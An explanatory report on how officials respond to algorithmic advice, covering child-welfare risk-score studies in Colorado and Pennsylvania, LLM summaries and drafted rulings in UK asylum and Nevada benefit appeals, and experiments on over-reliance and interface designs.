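
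Between November 2020 and March 2022, the tool showed scores for randomly chosen households and withheld them for the rest. Households generally kept their assignment if somebody reported them again. Each team first heard the full allegation, then someone, usually the supervisor, opened the tool, and the discussion continued until everyone agreed. Teams didn't have to consult the score, but they recorded one in their notes in 73% of cases where it was available, and some may have looked without writing it down.

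Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. These were a good source for measuring outcomes because an agency's own records of maltreatment depend partly on whom it investigates. Children in the control group averaged 0.17 hospital visits for injuries, and children whose teams could see the score averaged 21% fewer. Their score was also 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of harm that combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect. The number of investigations did not rise.

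These results are encouraging but tentative. The injury figure misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the index just meets it (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them. A simple count of the relevant visits fell by 13% (p = 0.10). They detected no change in repeat reports or removals to foster care, though there were too few removals to detect even a large change. However, all six kinds of visit became less frequent. For 11% of children in the treatment group, teams tried to open the score but found it unavailable. These children did about as well as the control group, as one would expect if the score was what helped.

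### How the score may have helped

Teams investigated children with low and high scores at nearly the same rate, whether or not they could see the scores. This rules out the obvious explanation, that teams with the score investigated more of the high-scoring children.

But the teams did choose different families. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score. The agency investigated neither group at that point, so the difference probably reflects better choices about whom to leave alone. Among the families they did investigate, the share of children with injuries rose from 6% to 11% when the team had seen the score. The investigators who found these injuries usually did not know the score.

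Grimon and Mills think the score shifted the teams' attention to facts the model lacked. If a family has a dozen earlier reports, a team without the score could spend most of its discussion sorting through them. A team that sees this history summarized as a score of 19 may instead ask what is different this week and who now has custody. The meeting notes offer some support for this. When the score was available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". These are small changes in notes of uneven quality, and the first is only marginally significant (p = 0.059).

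The tool also reduced harm mainly in difficult cases, where the child's notes expressed uncertainty, the team's discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital. This is what one would expect if bounded rationality limited the teams' decisions and the tool eased that limit. Discussions did not become noticeably shorter, so the teams apparently spent any effort they saved on other aspects of the case.

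Teams may also have had a good reason not to follow the score. The score predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care, but the team has to decide whether a visit would help. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year, and another visit might achieve little. A team could therefore investigate a child with a score of 8 ahead of one with a 20 and still meet the rational benchmark.

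Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any score, high or low, worked only as a reminder to think about family history. A trial could test this by giving some teams the score and others only a prompt to review the family's record. If both groups did equally well, the agency might not need to maintain a model.

### Would the score have done as well alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law would not allow it. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and they may not investigate a family with a long history if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect.

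Grimon and Mills simulated this missing group instead. They took the control group and supposed that the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. They used a child's actual outcome when this rule led to the same decision the workers had made. When workers had investigated a child who would not have been investigated under the rule, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have done no worse without a visit, which favours the algorithm. For children who would have been investigated only under the rule, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit helps.

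Under realistic assumptions, the teams that had the score did slightly better than this generous version of the algorithm, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. The trial supports the conclusion that they outperformed people alone, but the comparison with the algorithm alone is closer to a draw, though it gave the algorithm some advantage.

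The algorithm's designers had also not given it the allegation, which is the most important document in the case. A model that could read the allegation might do better alone. The county's teams and their tool complemented each other partly because each had something the other lacked, and a more capable tool would leave the workers less to add.

The trial's results on fairness are less certain. In the control group, Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, came to more harm than other children. These gaps were 50–80% smaller when the score was available, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps taken together, but Grimon and Mills have since traced it to a software error and corrected it.

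Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. This would be important if it held up elsewhere, since many critics expect risk scores to make racial disparities worse. But only 170 children, about 4% of the sample, were Black, and after splitting them by score and trial group, some comparisons involve as few as 23 children.

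### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The tool in the Colorado trial worked properly, but a similar one in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, malfunctioned for a time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined how hotline workers used its scores.

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help these workers decide which calls to investigate. It combines two predictions, one of foster care and one of another report, into a score from 1 to 20. If any child's foster care score is 18 or higher, the system labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros. As a result, the tool had shown some workers incorrect scores, although most of the errors were small.

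Workers investigated 66% of all families that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing danger that the score understated. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those in which the fault had lowered the score and about 30% of the others. After investigators visited, the agency accepted more than half of the cases with lowered scores for services, and 15% of the others.

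"By mistake" means that the score differed from the model's intended output. Nobody knows which children were in danger, so the study cannot show that each override was right. Workers could also have produced these figures without noticing any errors. They still had the call and the county's records, and someone who read those records would tend to agree with the correct score because the model uses the same records. The agency still benefits, because a worker who forms her own view from good evidence protects families from a faulty score even if she doesn't suspect that the score is wrong.

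Workers' review is far from complete protection against false flags. Workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families, compared with about 45% of all cases, so the false flags may have led to investigations of some families who would otherwise have been left alone. But many of the wrongly flagged families probably had fairly high correct scores too, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

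Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case, much as Polish counsellors had to give a written justification, yet they still closed about a third of these cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could see the original data and had learned the job before the tool arrived. It is not yet known whether people who have only ever worked with the score would do as well.

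### What workers said in Douglas County

Douglas County, also in Colorado, allowed researchers to record its screening teams soon after it introduced a tool from the same developers. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports. A random subset of these reports went to teams with access to the score. Those teams were told to discuss the report and reach an initial view before opening the score. They then had to take the score into account in their final decision.

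When the score matched what they had decided, workers accepted it with comments such as "makes sense". They dismissed scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When the score contradicted them, they usually argued that it gave too much weight to old reports or to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or that it missed circumstances they knew about. In one case a team closed a report despite a score of 19, reasoning that the agency had already investigated the concerns behind it.

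Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse because important information was missing, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had decided not to act on a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation. Across all the reports, the score had no detectable relationship with the final decision.

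### Can both findings be right?

The Douglas transcripts look like a clear case of selective adherence. Workers never criticised a score that matched their own judgment, although their objections applied equally to those scores. One objection was that the tool does not take the allegation into account, which would make a score of 2 as unreliable as a 19.

This inconsistency may do less damage than it seems to. A team that has already decided to close a case before seeing a score of 2 would have closed it anyway. Accepting the 2 too readily matters only if it stops the team from making another check, though some workers did seem to treat agreement as the end of their work. Their objections to contradictory scores were also often reasonable. The tool did not have the allegation, and a high score is a weak reason to open a new investigation when a social worker is already in contact with the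 family.

Ignoring middling scores is also partly sensible, because such a score means the family is fairly typical of those reported and should not change anyone's mind much. But the workers seem to have read the scale as if risk rose evenly from 1 to 20, when it rises steeply only near the top. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, a 15 meant a 14% chance of foster care, compared with 48% for a 20, so a 12 was much closer in risk to a low score than to a high one. The screens in both counties showed these percentages, but the teams talked only about the scores.

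The workers' habits may have done little harm, but that does not explain how a score could improve decisions. The timing of the score might explain it. Teams in the trial saw the score before their main discussion, when it could still affect what they asked, whereas those in Douglas County saw it after forming a view, when it could help only by changing their minds. If the score works by directing attention, showing it last would remove most of its benefit. However, nobody has randomised the order, and the two counties differ in other ways.

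Scores and decisions were almost unrelated in both counties, yet the trial also found fewer injuries. An agency that judges a tool by how often staff follow it could therefore abandon one that was helping. Eiermann and colleagues take the weak relationship as a sign that the tool had little influence, which is a natural reading of the transcripts, but the Douglas study did not measure what happened to the children. A larger trial in the county was designed to measure this, but Grimon and Mills report that it lacked the statistical power to detect such outcomes, partly because of the pandemic.

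The favourable trial result may be a fluke, or may depend on something unusual about that county. Eiermann (2024) used data on more than a million investigations in 121 American counties and found that adopting risk models did not make later confirmed maltreatment less likely, though the effects varied by county. This weighs heavily against a single trial with a p-value of 0.046, but the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Counties do not adopt tools at random, and confirmed maltreatment depends on which families an agency investigates. The trial also found no improvement in the agency's own records of repeat reports, and its evidence of benefit comes from hospitals.

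### Conditions for doing better together

Grimon and Mills suggest that the trial succeeded because workers had information that the tool lacked, knew what went into the score, and made decisions as a group. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Private information is the best-supported explanation, and Amin and colleagues' mathematical model also supports it. In all three counties, social workers knew the details of the new allegation, which the algorithm lacked. But private information is not enough, since the bail judges also had some and most of them used it badly. An account of what happened to a child this week is probably better evidence than the judges' extra information, and social workers have practice in assessing such accounts.

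Knowing the tool's inputs helps an official avoid counting evidence twice or leaving it out. The trial county trained its workers with examples, and at the end its supervisors still remembered correctly that the score only summarised history. In Douglas County, however, several workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. A worker who believes that the score already reflects a father's convictions may give them no further weight, and then nobody has considered them at all. A short list of inputs is easier to remember, but it makes the tool's predictions less accurate than they could be. Grimon and Mills argue that giving a tool more data does not necessarily help when a person makes the decision.

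The case for group discussion is the weakest. Every team in the trial made its decisions as a group, so the trial could not compare groups with individuals, and the differences between larger and smaller teams were too imprecise to show whether discussion helped. Working in pairs did not help the students in the flight simulator, and Allegheny's workers resisted faulty scores without a team of five. The two reversals in Douglas County do suggest one way a group could help. Each time, the score gave one worker a reason to voice a doubt, and the others then agreed to change a decision they had just made.

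## What changes when the advice is written text instead of a score?

Child protection teams in Colorado and Pennsylvania could resist a misleading risk score partly because they knew the details of the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use. Some agencies now also give officials tools based on large language models, which summarise files, answer policy questions and draft decisions. An official who works from a summary may never read the page of the file that would have shown her the summary was wrong.

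Few governments have published evaluations of tools that give officials written advice. The British Home Office has published one, and its specialists have since checked some of the tool's interview summaries and failed about a fifth of them. In experiments, written advice that is mostly right makes people more accurate, but they often accept it when it is wrong. They may not learn to distrust a bad source unless someone tells them the right answers. The participants were mostly physicians, students and other volunteers, not officials.

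### How text goes wrong

A risk score can only be too high or too low, but a summary of an asylum interview can misstate a fact or leave it out. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Suppose a woman says on page 31 that soldiers came back for her brother after she fled. If the summary has "cousin" instead of "brother", a caseworker who finds the passage will see the mistake. If the summary omits the visit, the caseworker has nothing to look up and will learn of it only by reading the transcript. Checking what a summary includes may take a few minutes, but checking for omissions takes about as long as working without a summary.

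Good prose from a language model is also a poor sign of accuracy. When a colleague writes a summary in a hurry or without understanding the case, the writing often shows it. A language model writes smoothly even when its summary is wrong, so the official loses a warning sign she may have relied on for years.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had some participants discuss a reasoning question in writing with a language model and showed others only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than the hints. But the model was more persuasive when arguing for a correct answer than for a wrong one only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. A written file note cannot respond to objections as a conversation can, so its effect may be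 smaller.

Disagreeing with a draft also takes more work than disagreeing with a score. An official who overrides a score picks the other option and perhaps types a short reason. If she rejects a drafted decision, she has to write another, with her own reasons. In the earlier formula, this raises k, the effort needed to act on a mistake once she has found it. The increase is largest in complicated cases, where a decision takes longest to write.

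### Asylum interviews in Britain

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested two tools in 2024. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview. The other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country by finding and summarising official policy notes. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The policy search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Both figures are based on caseworkers' own logs of their work.

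The evaluation also reports that the tools did not affect the quality of decisions, because a sample from each group passed review at similar rates. This is weak evidence about the summaries, since technical specialists had read every one beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore did not test whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary. Even so, 23% of the caseworkers who answered a survey were not fully confident in the summaries, though that is only about six of 26 people.

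*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that all asylum caseworkers have had the policy search since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026. Specialists no longer read every summary first. They checked 203 between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203.

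If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the sample is large enough to put the first failure rate between roughly 16% and 28%, even though the campaigners object that it covers only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The greater concern is that caseworkers receive nearly all the other summaries unchecked.

It is also hard to tell whether the summaries have become worse since the pilot, because the test has changed. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's marking rules. A summary fails if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case, or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for this. The pilot's 9% included summaries with missing information. The new test is therefore more lenient about omissions,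 but it may also fail accurate summaries for being unhelpful.

Caseworkers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reading the transcript, and infers that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This slightly overstates the point, because people can read a long document faster when they know what it is about. But a caseworker who reads as carefully as before loses much of the saving. If 9% of summaries are faulty and she would catch 60% of the faults by reading the full transcript, spending the extra 23 minutes is in her own interest only if an uncorrected fault would take up more than about seven hours of her time.

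Her managers may not encourage her to spend them. The government's borders inspectorate surveyed 252 decision-makers in July 2025 for *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026). Of these, 84% thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% thought they prioritised quality. Staff typically left the job after about 11 months, so many had little experience to compare a summary with.

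Claimants have some protection when the person who interviews them also decides their claim, because someone who heard about the soldiers may notice that the summary does not mention them. In the same survey, 73% of decision-makers said that they always or often worked this way. The protection weakens as memories fade, and the Electronic Immigration Network reports that the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. The number of initial decisions per month has also fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025. Many things besides the tools affect these figures, but the minutes saved have not yet led to more decisions.

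The claimant is the person most likely to spot an omission, but claimants do not see the summary and nobody tells them it exists. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At a 15% failure rate, even 1,000 summaries would include about 150 bad ones. Caseworkers may be missing the faults, or noticing them and not bothering to report them.

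Less information is available about the policy search, which the inspectorate found varied in effectiveness and reliability. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing had stopped. Inspectors also found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters, which the department does not allow. In October the inspectorate was considering whether to examine the approved tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

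### Drafted rulings in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency has gone further, with a Google tool that drafts rulings when people appeal a decision about unemployment benefits. A state employee called a referee still holds the hearing. The tool then reviews the evidence, checks the law and writes a decision for the referee to approve. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the agency would start using the tool within weeks. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in the same outlet, describes it as already in use.

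| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the ruling | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes, by software |
| Reviewing the draft | not needed | 10 to 30 minutes, by staff |

The agency itself estimates that a ruling that used to take three hours would now need at most half an hour of staff time, while one that used to take ten minutes would save nothing. Nearly all of the saving would therefore come from hard cases, where a referee also has the strongest reason to accept the draft because rejecting it leaves her the most to write.

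In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not draw on all the documents. The agency's director says both faults are now fixed. The contract requires the tool to reach a decision that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, which is a target and not a measured result. A test that checks only the decision could pass a draft that reached the right result for the wrong legal reason, which would matter if the claimant went to court.

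Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, claims that the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75%. But DETR was still testing the tool on old appeals in early 2026, so the figure cannot describe live cases. The agency does not appear to have published an error rate from live use.

British immigration judges may use a restricted version of Copilot to summarise evidence, list the disputed issues and fill in decision templates, but not to analyse evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The permitted tasks are difficult to separate from analysis, because deciding which issues are in dispute is part of judging a case. A judge may not think to consider an issue missing from the list.

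### What a citation does

Neither government has measured how often officials catch mistakes in the text. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could change their own answers.

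The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When only one party was right at first, the result depended heavily on what the physician thought of the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Tool right, physician wrong: switched to the tool's answer | Tool wrong, physician right: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
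| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The drop in resistance from 92% to 35% is probably too large to be due to chance, even with so few cases. But it does not prove that citations caused physicians to accept wrong answers. Nobody assigned supportive citations at random, and a physician who found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

Trusting the citations was also sensible. In the first row, the tool was right in 121 of 144 disagreements, so switching was usually the better choice. Overall, the physicians relied on the tool too little. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that the tool alone was right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average, and it is more likely with exam questions, where the physician has no patient to examine.

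An official reviewing a drafted ruling is in a similar position if the draft cites a real statute that seems to fit. She is right to take the citation as a good sign, but doing so makes it harder to notice the occasional statute that does not apply.

### Learning when to distrust a tool

Officials may learn from experience which tools to distrust only if they find out whether the advice was right. Jones and colleagues had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers do not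 treat as a real difference.

The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, undergraduates chose correctly between two options only 47% of the time, so participants had little knowledge to help them spot the assistant's mistakes. A caseworker knows more about her cases, and no agency would knowingly keep a tool that was always wrong. Still, participants trusted the assistant highly at first and lowered their trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes, which officials often don't see. *An inspection of asylum casework* reports that, after a change of computer system, the Home Office could not tell its decision-making units the outcomes of appeals against their decisions. Even a working system would provide outcomes only for decisions that people appealed, and if the Home Office lost an appeal, that would not necessarily show that the summary was at fault.

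Advice may also discourage people from admitting that they do not know. Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and gave some of them access to a model that usually answered wrongly. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports the results.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a payment for accuracy |
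|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 44% | 3% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 27% | 9% | 16% |
| Confidence | 30% | 76% | not reported |

The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary tools, because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more relevant, because an official who does not know the answer can ask for another document or arrange a second interview. Between October 2024 and June 2025, nearly 18% of completed asylum interviews needed another one. A fluent summary could make an incomplete interview look complete, and the caseworker might then decide the claim without asking the missing questions. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and people have much less reason to be careful with film trivia than with an asylum claim.

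### Would better models solve the problem?

One objection is that models are improving quickly. The Home Office tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the physicians saw answers from Llama 4 Scout. On a larger set of similar questions, Chanda and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5 was right about 93% of the time, while the weakest model they tested, without access to sources, was right 77% of the time. An agency that replaced an old model with a current one would probably see fewer mistakes.

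For citizens, what matters is the share of cases in which the tool makes a mistake and the official misses it:

mistakes that get through = e × (1 − s)

where e is the tool's error rate and s is the share of its errors that the official catches. Suppose 15% of summaries are faulty and she catches 60% of the faults, so that 6% of cases go wrong. If a better model lowers the error rate to 5%, citizens gain even if she stops checking altogether. If it lowers the rate only to 10%, and she now catches 20%, the share that gets through rises to 8%. A large improvement in the model is therefore safe on this measure however officials react, but a modest one may not be.

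She might catch a smaller share partly because people miss more errors when errors are rare. The remaining mistakes may also be more convincing, and the physicians' results show how much this could matter. Suppose a better model made none of the mistakes that lacked a supportive citation. Cases in which the tool was wrong and the physician had started out right would fall from 48 to 23. But the physicians had already resisted nearly all of the mistakes this removed, so the number who gave up a right answer would fall only from 17 to 15. Their rate of resisting wrong advice would drop from 65% to 35%, though slightly fewer patients would come to harm.

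Developers may also fix omissions later than other faults, because a missing fact is harder for testers to notice too. Nevada's testers could see that a draft cited the wrong law, and the agency could ask for a correction. In a recent informal test of four chatbots on health questions, Illingworth found that the false statements had gone but the omissions remained.

Without a summary, a tired caseworker working from a long transcript also leaves things out. In the year to October 2025, when few caseworkers had the summaries, Home Office reviewers rated only 54% of sampled asylum decisions as satisfactory. They judged 6% to be probably wrong or to contain a serious error on a matter such as safeguarding. Even flawed summaries could lead to better decisions, though the pilot did not test any flawed ones.

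## Which changes to the tool help officials judge its advice?

Most agencies can change what a tool shows and when, though few can give every official an extra half-hour per case. Researchers have tried making people commit to an answer before they see the advice, adding explanations, showing evidence without a recommendation, and withholding advice where it does not help. The changes that worked best made mistakes easier to find. Explanations that only made the advice sound reasonable often had no effect and sometimes did harm. Most participants were paid a few dollars to take part online, so it's uncertain how far these results apply in a benefits office.

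### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation first tend to start from it, as the Greek teachers did with someone else's mark. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts this habit by making users think about the case when deciding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are used for the same purpose.

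Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted cognitive forcing to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, while a third group waited 30 seconds for it and a fourth had to click a button to see it.

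| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Over all the questions, forcing made no difference. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the figures imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% of the time under forcing. An agency might accept that drop in return for less over-reliance if the tool's mistakes do more harm than its staff's, for instance because they repeatedly affect the same kind of claimant.

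Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives an agency no reason to prefer one over the others.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, a task much closer to casework than choosing ingredients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, and they did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The dermatology physicians had also answered before they saw the language model's answer, but some still abandoned right answers.

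Making officials record their own view first helps with inattention but worsens a shortage of time. If the official with 40 cases and 420 minutes a day spends two minutes per case recording a first view, she loses 80 minutes and can make 9 full checks instead of 14. The Colorado trial is another reason for caution, because the teams that did better saw the score before their main discussion.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

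Explanations often just make officials more willing to agree with the tool, though they are meant to show when it has gone wrong. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. Among the Dutch police officers, a short explanation made no significant difference to trust. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals made worse decisions when the AI explained its recommendation than when it gave the recommendation alone.

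Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that these failures occur because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it, similar to the earlier formula. On this account, an explanation helps only if checking with it takes much less effort than doing the task alone. Reading a written argument about a passage takes about as long as reading the passage, so many people skip both and accept the answer.

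In an online experiment, 731 participants solved mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and in some versions the screen also highlighted its path. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but had no detectable effect in small and medium ones, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. The same path written out as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation at all. In a small extra test, the line changed colour where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

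Participants also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. So a good part of over-reliance seems to be a response to effort and reward, which an agency can change.

But most government decisions can't be checked as conclusively as a path through a maze, which is certainly wrong if it crosses a wall. Suppose a caseworker learns that a high risk score rests mainly on three old referrals. She can check that the referrals exist, but that doesn't tell her whether the child is in danger this week. Explanations of this kind should help most with facts that officials can check in the file, such as a date or a sum of money, and least with predictions.

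*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which working loan evaluators assessed applications with an algorithm, sometimes with its rationale and sometimes without. The evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone. Lu says in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing the rationale made evaluators' overrides better, but not much more frequent. Evaluators were more likely to disagree when the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another or did not fit the case, such as a spotless repayment record given as a main factor in refusing a loan. The gain came from rejecting fewer good borrowers, without a significant rise in risky approvals. Evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse.

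An evaluator has to know the case to notice that a reason doesn't fit it. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about the borrower. The combination also reduced gender bias. If an agency gives its staff a summary and an explanation and expects them to skip the file, they would lack the detailed information those evaluators had.

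### Explanations people would rather not see

Some tools show an explanation only if the user presses a button. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested who presses it. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 online participants acted as loan officers and reviewed pairs of unemployed people seeking real $10,000 loans. In each pair, an algorithm rated one borrower's chance of default at under 10% and the other's at over 90%.

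Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants were more likely to override the algorithm when the explanations showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But participants whose bonus depended on repayment sought out the ratings and avoided the explanations. In one version of the study, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations than participants whose pay did not depend on the outcome.

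Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, meaning that these people had a motive not to know, which extra time would not have removed. This fits the results better than the possibility that they skipped the explanations simply because knowing the reason would not earn them anything. In that case, they should have skipped them just as often when the explanations contained nothing about race or gender, but in that version the gap between the two groups almost vanished.

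People can also undervalue an explanation by mistake. In Chan's other experiment, the AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, the rating was probably wrong. But participants' offers fell by 25.6%. Offers rose, by 23.7%, only when participants were led through this reasoning.

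An official who has interviewed the claimant has information the tool lacks, so she has the most to gain from learning what the tool based its recommendation on, but she may not realise this. That is a good argument for showing the tool's reasons automatically, provided she can check them. A persuasive paragraph on every screen would probably make officials rely on the tool too much.

### Evidence without a verdict

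A tool can also do the searching and leave the conclusion to the person. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters to judge whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. Groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none.

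The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low. The assistant's verdict was right for 60.5% of them, and unaided raters were right for 69.3%. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations reached 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they made no detectable difference (64.0% against 61.5%).

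Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better still when the assistant was right, at up to 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, as did raters who saw a verdict with a confidence level. The harm from a bare verdict was not statistically significant, though this doesn't establish that a bare verdict is safe. A verdict may mislead people most when something beside it seems to support it, as the citations did for the physicians.

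Hiding the verdict makes sense for the kinds of case in which the tool is weak, but not for every case. The assistant was often wrong about these sentences, whereas a good tool is usually right. Suppose that a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100 and that officials respond to it as the raters did. In those 95 cases, adding the reasoning and verdict to the evidence would raise officials' accuracy from about 79% to 86%, which is about six more correct decisions. In the other five, officials with the evidence alone would get about three right, so adding the verdict could lose at most three correct decisions.

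The quotations also stopped helping once the raters had more practice. In a later round, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Officials who have done the job for years may resemble these practised raters more than the beginners. Since the tool selects the quotations, an official who reads only those can still miss whatever it left out, as with a summary.

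### Advice only where it helps

Jain and colleagues also tried dividing the work by letting the assistant's verdict stand when its confidence was high and giving people the other sentences, with the quotations. Accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 80.6% for people alone (taking the majority view of several raters). But nobody reviewed the high-confidence verdicts, which covered about 85% of the sentences, so this is partial automation and an agency could not call it human oversight of every case.

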